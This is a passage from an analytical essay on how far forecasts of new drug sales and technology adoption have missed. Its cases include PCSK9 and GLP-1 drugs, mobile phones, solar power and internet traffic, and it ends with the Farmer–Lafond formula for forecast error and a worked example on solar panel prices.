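The worst overestimate in the Broder sample was for the PCSK9 inhibitors and came from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. ICER forecast that the first two of these cholesterol injections would cost $7.2 billion in one year. They sold $192 million in 2016, so the ratio of forecast cost to actual sales was 37.5. That ratio depends on when the counting starts. An earlier version of the analysis, published in Pharmaceutical Processing World, projected sales of $83 million from the first few quarters, which would have made the ratio 87.

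ICER probably did not mean the $7.2 billion as a forecast. *Challenges with Forecasting Budget Impact*, by Snider, Sussell and colleagues, examined six ICER reports from before 2016. To project the use of new drugs, ICER assumed "unmanaged uptake", the number of patients who would take a drug if insurers did nothing to limit it. American insurers nearly always limit use, for example by requiring a doctor to get approval before prescribing or by charging patients a larger share of the price. ICER's projections were 7.4 times actual uptake for a heart failure drug and 54 times actual uptake for hepatitis C treatments. ICER dropped the assumption in 2017. The Innovation and Value Initiative funded the study, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog by the Initiative's research director.

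The PCSK9 estimate dates from the period when ICER made this assumption, so it is better read as the cost if insurers imposed no restrictions. A budget planner can use it as a warning, but it is unfair to score it as a prediction. Without it, the average ratio in the Broder sample falls from 5.5 to about 4.2, which is still high, and the remaining estimates may include others made in the same way.

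Insurers may even have restricted the drugs in response to the estimates. Broder's firm points out that at least one major manager of drug benefits required prior approval for four of the five drugs with the highest pre-launch estimates, or put them in its costliest tier. If insurers did this because they feared a $7.2 billion bill, the estimate helped cause the low sales that made it look far too high.

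Even so, Fierce Pharma's *Failure to launch?* counts the two drugs, Repatha and Praluent, among the high-profile disappointments in heart disease. A better forecast would have had to predict how strongly insurers would resist an expensive new kind of drug for a very common condition, and forecasters had no earlier drug of this kind to learn from.

### The GLP-1 drugs

Analysts made the opposite mistake with the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin and reduces appetite. The later drugs in the class surprised them. According to S&P Global's *Visible Alpha GLP-1 Drug Monitor* (2024), US regulators approved the first GLP-1 drug, Byetta, for diabetes in 2005 and the first for obesity, Saxenda, in 2014. These early drugs sold only modestly. Sales boomed with semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes from 2017 and as Wegovy for obesity from 2021, and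 then with tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound.

Semaglutide is a follow-on drug by the usual definition. Tirzepatide is harder to classify because it also acts on a second hormone receptor, which no other approved drug did. Both were commercially new, though. Earlier obesity drugs had been weak or unsafe, so analysts had no record of what people would pay for one that reduced their weight by 15% to 20%.

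Most of the dates analysts were forecasting for haven't arrived yet, but their older consensus figures can be compared with later sales and expectations. The July 2023 figures come from S&P Global's *Analysts Forecast Lofty Revenues for Drugs Treating Type 2 Diabetes and Obesity* (2023), and most of the later ones come from Gupta (2026), *Wegovy's early lead to narrow as Eli Lilly prepares Foundayo launch*.

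| Drug | Earlier consensus forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wegovy (Novo Nordisk) | July 2023: $12.0 billion in 2030 | Sold about $12.4 billion in 2025 |
| Mounjaro (Eli Lilly) | July 2023: $20.6 billion in 2030 | April 2026: $7 billion expected in the first quarter of 2026 alone |
| Orforglipron, a pill (Eli Lilly) | March 2024: $9.3 billion in 2033 | April 2026: $14.2 billion expected in 2030 |
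| CagriSema (Novo Nordisk) | March 2024: $23.7 billion in 2033 | September 2026: Novo hopes for more than $23 billion in 2035 from its whole pipeline |

In 2025, Wegovy reached the sales that analysts in 2023 had forecast for 2030. Analysts now expect its sales to slip to $11.4 billion in 2026 and be $12.3 billion in 2030, so the 2023 forecast may prove almost exactly right for 2030, though it was far too low for the years before. How accurate the forecast looks therefore depends on the year in which it is checked.

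Goldman Sachs has both raised and cut its forecast for the whole obesity market. In October 2023, when sales had recently reached a rate of $6 billion a year, the bank predicted they could reach $100 billion by 2030. Bloomberg reported around the start of June 2024 that the bank had raised this to $130 billion, partly because of Zepbound's approval. In spring 2025, the bank cut the forecast to $95 billion. In July 2026, it said in *Biotech Stocks Are Projected to Extend Rally Amid Innovation and M&A* that it had recently raised its forecast by 15% to $114 billion, which implies a previous figure of about $99 billion, slightly above the 2025 one.

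Goldman cut its forecast in 2025 mostly because it expected prices to fall faster, by 7% a year instead of about 2%. It calculated that each extra percentage point takes $6 billion off peak American sales, so this change alone would lower them by roughly $30 billion. Goldman's forecast for the American peak fell by less than that, from $95 billion to $70 billion. The bank also lowered its estimate of the chance that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, would cover the drugs, from 70% to 50%. It raised its forecast for peak sales outside the United States from $35 billion to $50 billion.

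Other forecasters also raised their numbers in 2026. The investment bank TD Cowen now expects GLP-1 sales of $150 billion in 2030 and 59 million patients, up from 46 million in its previous forecast (Paul, *TD Cowen Raises GLP-1 Sales Forecast To $150B By 2030*, June 2026). Its total includes diabetes, so it isn't comparable with Goldman's.

The best available sales figure uses yet another measure, list prices. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, puts sales of obesity medicines at $66 billion in 2025 and forecasts $92 billion for 2026. Companies receive much less than that. Hattem, Rovner and colleagues (2024) write in *Pharma, don't abandon the blockbuster drug model just yet* that discounts at large drug companies could be 50% or more. IQVIA's $66 billion is about two-thirds of the $100 billion that Goldman forecast for 2030, but the money companies actually collected may be closer to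 one-third.

Analysts who foresaw the GLP-1 boom could still misjudge which company would lead it. In 2023 Novo sold $24.9 billion of GLP-1 drugs and Lilly $12.4 billion, and the consensus forecast in March 2024 was that each would sell about $74 billion in 2033. Novo has since lost its lead in obesity to Lilly and more than two-thirds of its market value, Gardner (2026) reported in September in *Novo talks up drug launches in effort to win back investors*.

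The PCSK9 and GLP-1 cases are famous because their outcomes were extreme, so they are poor evidence about novelty in general. Hattem and colleagues examined the consensus forecasts of December 2016 for drugs that launched over the next three years, and found that analysts had forecast sales too close to those of an average drug. Most products that peaked below $250 million a year fell short of their forecasts, even though these had already been reduced for the risk of failure. Most of those that passed $1 billion beat their forecasts, and the largest sellers did so by the most. Drugs with plenty of precedent can also be badly underestimated. Sales of Biktarvy, an HIV pill whose main ingredient belongs to an established class, were about four times the forecast in 2021, a forecast-to-actual ratio of 0.25.

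## How far forecasts for new technologies missed

The Austrian insurers know what each drug company forecast and how many packs they later paid for. Nobody has a similar record for new technologies, because manufacturers rarely publish their sales forecasts and have no insurer to submit them to. Researchers have instead asked companies how accurate their forecasts were, or checked old published predictions against what happened. The companies report smaller errors than the drug data would suggest, but the best-known public forecasts missed by factors of 40 or 100, some too low and some too high.

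### What companies report about their own forecasts

The most quoted figures come from a survey that Kenneth Kahn, a marketing researcher, published in 2002. He asked companies how accurate their forecasts had been, on average, one year after launch. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, gives the results for six types of product.

| Type of product | What is new about it | Average accuracy |
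|---|---|---|
| Cost improvement | The same product, cheaper to make | 72% |
| Product improvement | A better version of an existing product | 65% |
| Line extension | An addition to an existing range | 63% |
| Market extension | An existing product offered to new buyers | 54% |
| New category entry | New to the company, though others already sell it | 47% |
| New-to-the-world | A category buyers have not seen before | 40% |
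| All types | | 58% |

Forecasts become steadily less accurate as the product gets less familiar, and the biggest drop comes when a company moves beyond its existing customers. But the samples were small. Only 29 companies gave a figure for cost improvements, the easiest products to forecast, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A fair number therefore forecast cost improvements no more accurately than the average company forecast products for a new market.

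Converting "40% accurate" into a forecast ratio requires knowing how each company calculated accuracy. Companies often define it as 100% minus the percentage error, which would mean that forecasts for new-to-the-world products missed by 60%. If a company divides the miss by actual sales, a 60% error is a forecast ratio of 1.6 or 0.4, depending on whether the forecast was too high or too low. If it divides by the forecast, the ratio is 2.5 or 0.63. "40% accurate" could therefore describe anything from a forecast 2.5 times too high to one 2.5 times too low.

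Averages of this kind can also hide the worst cases. A forecast of three times actual sales has an error of 200% and so an accuracy of −100%, which many companies would record as zero. The companies also assessed their own forecasts, and probably gave little attention to products they had withdrawn within the year.

Kahn and Chase (2018), in *The State of New-Product Forecasting*, surveyed 100 companies and still called the area "problematic and challenging". They focused on how companies make forecasts and on newer approaches that looked promising, so the 2002 averages remain the usual reference.

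An older study comes closer to a forecast ratio. *The Relationship of Actual and Predicted Sales and Profits in New-Product Introductions* (Tull, 1967) compared companies' sales forecasts for new products with actual sales. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) summarises Tull's results as a median absolute error of 26% and a median optimistic bias of about 22%, while *Forecasting for Marketing* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1999) gives a mean absolute error of about 65%.

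Tull's median error of 26% and mean error of 65% can both be right if a minority of the errors were very large. The larger half of the errors must have averaged at least 104%. Measured against actual sales, an underestimate can't miss by more than 100%, so some forecasts must have been more than double the actual sales. A lognormal fitted to the two medians would have a spread of only about 0.3 and a mean error of about 35%, roughly half of what Tull found. The Austrian data also had more extreme overestimates than the fitted curve allowed for, but the mismatch was milder.

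The typical error in Tull's study was far smaller than that of the drug companies, which missed by at least a factor of two in more than half of their Austrian forecasts. The products he studied probably included many improvements and line extensions, which Kahn's respondents found easiest to forecast. Only four of the 16 companies that responded to Tull said they gave confidence intervals with their forecasts.

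### Predictions of growth markets

For his book *Megamistakes*, the marketing professor Steven Schnaars checked published forecasts from dozens of studies, including one by the engineering company TRW (1966), *The Year 2000* by the futurist Herman Kahn (1967), and predictions in Newsweek, Business Week and the Wall Street Journal. Only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor. The successes included video recorders, microwave ovens and express mail, while the failures included quadraphonic stereo, picture telephones and interactive television. Most of the failed products flopped completely rather than selling slightly less than expected.

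Schnaars's 20% isn't comparable with Kenneth Kahn's 40%, because Schnaars counted the share of predictions that came true, while Kahn averaged how close companies' forecasts came to the actual results. Schnaars's sample probably also overrepresents bold predictions, since magazines tend to print striking ones.

Some of the failed forecasts were only early. Forecasters in the 1960s expected robots to mow lawns, and garden centres now sell robot lawnmowers. They also expected picture calls, which are now free on smartphones. But a company that built a factory in 1970 to meet the expected demand for either would still have lost money.

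Few researchers have compared technology forecasts with outcomes product by product, except in tests of particular methods, such as forecasting by analogy for consumer electronics. People remember the cases below because the forecasts were so wrong.

### Mobile phones

In 1980 McKinsey, working for the telephone company AT&T, projected that the United States would have 900,000 cell phone subscribers in 2000. The actual number was 109 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*. The forecast was 121 times too low, so the ratio of forecast to actual was 0.008. The natural log of that ratio is −4.8, which in absolute value is four times the spread of the Austrian drug forecasts. The country passed one million subscribers less than four years after commercial service began in October 1983, RCR Wireless reported, so it reached the forecast for 2000 about 13 years early.

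Sources disagree about who made the forecast. The World Bank's *One cell phone for every two humans* also names McKinsey, but Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, credit AT&T's Bell Labs and date the forecast to about ten years earlier. If they are right, the miss is even harder to excuse, because people were already signing up for cell service by the mid-1980s.

Prices and customers also changed. Sheth and Sisodia put the price of a hand-held phone in the mid-1980s at about $4,000, and the typical subscriber brought in $197 a month in 1985. By the time they wrote, the cheapest phones cost less than $100, monthly revenue per subscriber had fallen to about $70, and slightly more new phones were going to personal users than to businesses. The forecast of 900,000 may have been a reasonable estimate of how many people would pay 1980s prices.

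The miss is smaller when measured in revenue, a factor of about 43 (900,000 subscribers at $197 versus 109 million at $70). Forecasts for growing telecom markets persistently underestimate the number of subscribers and overestimate prices and revenue per user, according to Mallinson's *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE*.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake for another 15 years. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, Kelly (1996) of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, collected predictions that the trade press published in 1991 and 1992. One forecast was for 1.9 million European subscribers to GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995, but there were more than 7 million by the middle of that year. Three firms forecast the total number of European mobile subscribers in 2000, and the actual number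 passed two of the three forecasts by mid-1995. Another forecaster expected the market to grow by 15% a year, which would multiply it by 1.7 over four years. It grew by 48.8% a year from 1991 to 1995, which multiplied it by 4.9.

Kelly also listed five forecasts, published in 1995, of mobile subscribers worldwide in 2000. They ran from 200 million (Motorola) to 350 million (Ericsson), and the ITU forecast 260 million. The actual number was about 740 million, so the forecast ratios ran from 0.27 to 0.47. These forecasters had a decade of sales history, and nearly 80 million people already had a mobile phone. The ITU knew that earlier forecasts had been too low, but the actual number was still nearly three times its forecast.

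The five forecasts were close to each other, with a spread of only 0.21. Using their disagreement to measure uncertainty would have given an 80% range of about 200 million to 350 million, and even the top of that range was less than half the actual number.

### Solar power

In its 2000 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 18 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world had more than 700 gigawatts by then, about 40 times the projection.

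Later editions gave much higher figures, but solar power still overtook them quickly. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* reports that in 2010 the agency projected 294 gigawatts for 2030. Total capacity passed that level 14 years early, reaching about 305 gigawatts after a record year in 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. The 2011 edition projected that solar panels would generate 740 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, up from 20 in 2009. pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) reported a research firm's complaint that this was too low, and world solar generation passed that level around 2020.

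Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, charted the IEA's projections against actual installations. Year after year, the agency assumed that the pace of installation would level off, but it sped up instead. strategy+business' *Why Don’t We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* reports that the agency's figures fell short 15 years in a row.

pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports the agency's defence that these are scenarios, not forecasts. This is partly fair, because the 2011 figure assumed that governments would carry out every energy policy they had announced, in full and on time, so it shouldn't be faulted for leaving out subsidies announced later.

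But the IEA made the same mistake in its short-term outlooks, which it does call forecasts. The world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable capacity of all types in 2015. The agency then forecast 148 gigawatts for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. It later counted almost 165 gigawatts for 2016, with new solar capacity up 50%, in *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017). The forecast ratio was 0.90, but the IEA had predicted a fall and additions rose to another record.

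pv magazine credits the IEA with taking solar more seriously from its 2019 report onwards. *Beyond 2050* still cautions that the agency's more ambitious net-zero scenario may be conservative for solar, given the record: *Beyond 2050* (2025) uses that scenario as its reference case. Climate researchers have a similar problem with their own models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that most of their scenarios have less solar and wind capacity in 2020 than the world had actually built. Some even have less capacity in 2040 than exists today.

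### Internet traffic and moving walkways

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, telecom executives, officials and journalists made an error of similar size in the other direction. They believed that internet traffic was growing by 800% a year, or ninefold. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research labs, studied traffic in the core of the network and concluded that it was at most doubling each year, according to SAS's *How important is accurate telecom forecasting?* (2011). Companies invested on the basis of the higher figure. After the boom, telecom firms and their suppliers lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, though bad traffic figures can't have caused all of that.

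An error in a growth rate compounds. If internet traffic doubles every year, a forecast of 800% annual growth, or a ninefold increase, is 4.5 times too high after one year, 20 times after two and 91 times after three. The people who believed the 800% figure were right that the internet would be a huge success, and doubling every year is still very fast growth.

In 1972 the tyre company Goodyear forecast that moving walkways would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s, which Schnaars lists among the failures. The market barely appeared, so it's hard to say by what ratio the forecast missed. If the business had reached $50 million a year, the forecast would have been 120 times too high. The cell phone forecast was too low by about the same factor.

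| What was forecast | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ratio | ln of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mobile subscribers in 2000 (made in 1980) | 900,000 | 109 million | 0.008 | −4.8 |
| European GSM subscribers in 1995 (1991–92) | 1.9 million | Over 7 million | 0.27 or less | −1.3 |
| World mobile subscribers in 2000 (1995) | 200–350 million | About 740 million | 0.27–0.47 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| World solar capacity in 2020 (2000) | 18 GW | Over 700 GW | About 0.025 | −3.7 |
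| New renewable capacity in 2016 (2016) | 148 GW | Almost 165 GW | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| Growth in internet traffic over three years (late 1990s) | 729-fold | 8-fold at most | 91 or more | +4.5 |

These cases can't settle whether technology forecasts usually run high or low. Sheth and Sisodia call cellular a "rare instance" of a new technology that people wildly underestimated, while Daniel Gross, the editor of strategy+business, argues that experts repeatedly and massively underestimate new technologies. Gross's examples are the iPhone, Amazon Prime, the early motor car and solar power, all of which took off, so any forecast that missed their success was too low. Schnaars started from predictions of booms, so any that failed were too high. Both collections were selected in ways that bias the median, as was Deloitte's data on successful drugs. The cases do show hundredfold errors in both directions,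 which nothing in the drug data matches.

### Predictions that a technology will exist by a date

Many technology forecasts are predictions that something will exist or happen by a certain year, with no sales figure. Researchers score them as right or wrong.

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. They counted a forecast as correct if it missed the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was correct if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this test, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were, even though longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. Forecasters expected events too late about as often as too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen,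 and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Other researchers found much higher accuracy over longer periods. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten scoring each one. The average score was 0.76. They also cite a study of 18 predictions made in 1981 about mental health care, 13 of which proved right after 30 years. Half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, and random guessing would have got about nine right.

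Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any country had a tested prototype, a company had offered it for sale, or an army had used it, even experimentally. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 predicted a guided mortar round for 2020 and one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score that as a full hit, but Fye et al. would score it as a miss because their window for a hit would have opened in 2012.

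The list of 81 also contains predictions that nearly contradict each other. One says that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another says that an aircraft's laser will be able to destroy another aircraft. Two predictions about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. Such pairs tend to average about half whatever happens, which may partly explain why direct-fire weapons had the lowest average of any category, 0.50.

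Forecasts about computing did better than others in all three main studies. Albright (2002), as summarised by Kott and Perconti, reviewed predictions for the year 2000 from Herman Kahn's 1967 book, one of Schnaars's sources. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communications were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti's scores averaged 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, though their data couldn't explain why. Albright's explanation is that the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost were already visible in 1967. Not every computing product fits this pattern, as forecasters have repeatedly expected driverless cars too soon.

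A hit rate depends on how daring the predictions are, because a forecaster who only predicts near-certainties will score close to 100%. A hit rate also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" of their study than the vagueness of the old predictions, and point out that a country can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives.

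Above all, a hit rate doesn't measure how widely people adopted a technology. By this measure, a 1980 prediction that Americans would be able to buy a cell phone by 2000 was correct, and so was the forecast of 900,000 subscribers. Predictions of picture telephones also count as correct because AT&T started selling them in 1970, although hardly anyone bought them. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because whether armies buy a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as on the technology.

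TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, comes closer to measuring uptake. Its experts predict the year when 30% of the potential market in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Halal (2013), cited by Kott and Perconti, reports that at a ten-year horizon the average error was about three years in one direction and one year in the other. A three-year error in the date can mean a large error in the number of users. In a market growing by 48.8% a year, as the mobile phone market was in the early 1990s, the number would be wrong by a factor of 3.3.

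## How error changes with the time horizon and with early sales data

Forecast error tends to grow with the time horizon, because more can happen before the forecast date. Sales data reduce the error, since each month of figures replaces some of the guesswork about how many people want the product. Most records of past forecasts mix the two effects, because a forecaster who waits for data is also forecasting less far ahead.

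The Austrian drug forecasts isolate the effect of the horizon because companies submitted figures for all three years when they applied, and Kossmeier and colleagues scored those original figures. The share of drugs whose forecast missed by more than a factor of two rose from 50% in the first year to 55% in the second and 56% in the third. Fitting a lognormal to each year gives spreads of about 1.0, 1.13 and 1.15, so most of the error was already present in the first-year forecasts. A company that misjudges how many patients will take a drug makes much the same mistake for every year.

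In Stockholm, forecasting a year further ahead made far more difference to accuracy. Early each year, the regional health authority forecasts its spending on medicines for that year and the next. *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure* (Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) compared the predicted and actual changes in spending for 106 groups of drugs, such as antivirals, over about ten years of these forecasts. Forecasts for the same year explained 58% of the variation in the actual changes, and forecasts made a year earlier explained only 5%. The contrast with Austria is partly due to scoring, because a change in spending is harder to predict than its level, which is usually close to the previous year's.

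The error in analysts' forecasts of peak sales fell only slowly, from 71% a year before launch to 45% six years after, but the peak could still be years away. Dutch researchers measured the value of sales data month by month.

### The Dutch cancer drugs

Geenen, Belitser and colleagues (2020), in *A novel method for predicting the budget impact of innovative medicines*, tried to predict monthly Dutch spending on new cancer drugs over each drug's first 45 months. They used data on drugs that European regulators approved between 2000 and 2017 and calculated spending as list price times volume.

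The model is a regression on the logarithm of monthly spending, fitted to 25 drugs that had sales before May 2012. In the model, spending follows a curve that depends on features known at approval, such as the tumour site, the type of molecule and whether the drug is first-in-class. Each drug also has its own starting level and growth rate. Before a drug has any sales, the model can only assign it the average level and growth rate for drugs with its features. Refitting the model as sales come in moves both estimates towards the drug's own record.

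Geenen and colleagues then tested the model on 44 newer drugs:

1. They took one drug, hid its sales, fitted the model to the other drugs' sales up to its launch, and predicted its spending in each of the 45 months.
2. They added the drug's first month of sales and the other drugs' latest figures, refitted the model, and predicted months 2 to 45.
3. They continued one month at a time until only month 45 was left, which gave 1,035 predictions for a drug with a complete record (45 + 44 + … + 1).
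4. They did the same for the other 43 drugs.

Geenen and colleagues kept the variables chosen using the original 25 drugs but re-estimated the coefficients at every step, so each fit used only sales data available to a forecaster at the time.

The error measure, e^|ln(observed ÷ predicted)|, is the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low, so a forecast of twice or half the actual spending has an error of 2.

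With no sales data, predictions were wrong by a mean factor of 6.37. Across all the predictions, the mean error was a factor of 2.94 and the median was 1.57. The 5th percentile was 1.04 and the 95th was 8.59. Most of the improvement came with the first five months of sales data. The error stopped falling after about ten months, and the median then stayed between 1.20 and 1.42.

If the log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a mean error of 6.37 implies a spread of roughly 1.6, somewhat wider than the Austrian companies' spread before launch. Median errors of 1.20 to 1.42 imply a spread of only 0.3 to 0.5. By this estimate, ten months of sales data reduced the spread by at least two-thirds.

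The bell curve understates the worst misses. With an overall median of 1.57, it would put the 95th percentile at about 3.7, less than half the actual 8.59. One reason is that the overall figures mix predictions made with no data and predictions made with years of it.

The 19,681 test points also contain much less information than 19,681 independent points would, because they come from only 44 drugs. If one drug's sales change unexpectedly, hundreds of its predictions go wrong together. The 11 drugs with complete records supplied 1,035 points each, or 58% of the total. Geenen and colleagues treated the points as independent when they tested for bias, and reported that the model underestimated sales slightly more often than it overestimated them (51.5% of the time, p < 0.0001). With only 44 drugs, a split that close to even is no evidence of bias.

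The researchers also limited extreme predictions, raising 930 to a floor of €5,000 a month and cutting 44 to a ceiling of twice the highest monthly spending in the data. Without the ceiling, some predictions were larger than the whole Dutch healthcare budget. Removing the ceiling made little difference to the results, but removing the floor raised the mean error from 2.94 to 8.00 and hardly changed the median.

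Geenen and colleagues compare their model with the companies' forecasts in Wales. About 48% of the model's predictions came within 40% of actual spending, compared with 20% of the companies' forecasts. But the companies had no sales data, while the model lacked them for only about 1,200 of its predictions (6%), so the comparison mostly shows the value of having sales figures.

It is less obvious why the error stopped falling after ten months. The test ended at month 45, so predictions made with more data were also for nearer dates, and both differences should have kept reducing the error. A few months of sales are probably enough to estimate a drug's sales level and, roughly, its growth rate. The remaining error would then come from events that haven't happened yet, such as a rival's launch or approval for a new use, which a longer sales history doesn't reveal.

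### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that separates these two kinds of error. They studied the cost of technologies, such as the price of solar panels per watt, rather than sales. They assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with a steady trend, so each year it changes from the previous year's value by the trend plus a random shock. A shock in one year therefore shifts the whole future path, and the cost has no tendency to return to its old trend line.

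The forecast is simple: take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. It can go wrong in two ways.

Future shocks are one source of error, even for a forecaster who knows the trend exactly. Suppose the noise in the series consists of independent yearly shocks that average zero and have a standard deviation of K. Because the shocks partly cancel, the expected squared error they cause grows only in proportion to time and is τ × K² after τ years.

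The other source of error is the trend, because the forecaster has to estimate it from past changes that also contain shocks. Averaging m yearly changes gives an estimate with an expected squared error of K² ÷ m. The forecast repeats this error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its expected square is τ² × K² ÷ m.

The past shocks that distorted the trend are independent of the future ones, so the two squared errors add:

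expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

More data shrinks only the second term, the error from not knowing the trend. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At shorter horizons, most of the squared error comes from future shocks, and at longer ones, most comes from not knowing the trend. With five years of data and a ten-year horizon, the terms are 10 and 20, so not knowing the trend accounts for two-thirds of the squared error.

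### A worked example: solar panels

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels up to 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. The log of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with noise of 0.15. A forecast for 2023 goes as follows:

1. **The centre.** Over ten years the log falls by 1.0, and 0.82 × e^−1.0 gives $0.30 per watt.
2. **The spread.** The terms in brackets are 10 + 100 ÷ 33, or 13.0. Multiplying by 0.15² gives 0.293, and the square root is 0.54.
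3. **The 80% range.** The factor is e^(1.28 × 0.54), or 2.0, so the range runs from $0.15 to $0.60.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* puts the 2023 cost of panels at about $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The forecast ratio is about 1.3, well inside the range. This is only one technology, and it is famous for its steady fall in price.

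The next table shows the factor for an 80% range at the same noise of 0.15, with a short record and a long one.

| Horizon | 5 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 6.8 | 3.0 |

A long record is hardly better than a short one for forecasting next year's cost, but it more than halves the error factor for forecasts 20 years ahead. The true factors for five years of data are larger than these, because such a short record also gives only a rough estimate of the noise.

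Noise varies widely between technologies, and Farmer and Lafond found that it was greater for those that improved faster. DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell in price much faster than solar panels, and its noise was higher, at 0.38. With five years of data and a five-year horizon, the factor is 4.7 for DRAM and 1.8 for solar panels.

### How well the predicted errors matched

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend and noise from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total.

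The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted at every horizon. Squared errors were about twice the predicted size, so a typical miss was about 1.4 times as large as expected. Errors also fell roughly as predicted when Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested.

They traced the shortfall to their assumption that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so the shocks cancelled out less than they had assumed. They added a parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 horizons. Because they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, the match is weaker support than it seems. Estimating the parameter directly from the cost records gives only about 0.25, which doesn't match the observed distribution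 of errors. Still, the match is some evidence for their explanation, because a single parameter could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons.

The correction raises the spread for solar panels in 2023 from 0.54 to 0.73 and widens the 80% range to between $0.12 and $0.77.

The choice of technologies may make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to leave out. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) warn in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that a database compiled from published examples probably has a strong sample bias. They extended the formula to forecasts that link cost to cumulative production instead of time, and across 51 technologies the observed errors were again compatible with the predicted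 ones. The two versions performed almost equally well, although the production version had the advantage of using actual future production.

Later evidence is mostly favourable, but much of it comes from the same researchers. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, which Farmer co-wrote, reports that the method's forecasts of renewable costs have so far typically fallen within their 95% ranges. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) cites backtests on more than 50 technologies, which probably overlap heavily with the original ones. But when *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from several methods with actual costs in 2019, all the methods had underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In Farmer and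 Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Errors can run in the same direction across many technologies, so they may not cancel out for a forecaster who covers several.

All of these are forecasts of cost, and the amount people buy is often much less steady. Lafond and colleagues list the noise in both for each technology, and for wind turbines it was 0.05 for cost and 0.57 for production. If production also follows a random walk, as they assume in part of their analysis, the 80% factor for wind turbines five years ahead is about 1.2 for cost and about 6 for production. The gap in noise was smaller for solar panels (0.15 for cost and 0.20 for production), and for DRAM the cost was noisier than production.

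### How often to revise a forecast

Both studies imply that forecasters should revise most often when a product is new. For a drug like those in the Dutch study, monthly revision is worthwhile for about the first ten months. After that, another month of sales data adds little, and the forecast needs changing mainly when something happens in the market. Geenen and colleagues estimate that an update would take only hours, so frequent revision is practical.

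The formula for technology costs gives a similar result over a longer timescale. Suppose a forecaster with five years of data wants to predict the cost ten years from now. The terms in brackets add up to 30. A year later, the horizon is nine years and the record is six years long, so the terms add up to 9 + 81 ÷ 6, or 22.5. Revising the forecast after that year therefore cuts the expected squared error by a quarter. If the forecaster had 30 years of data at the start, the same revision would cut it by only 13%.

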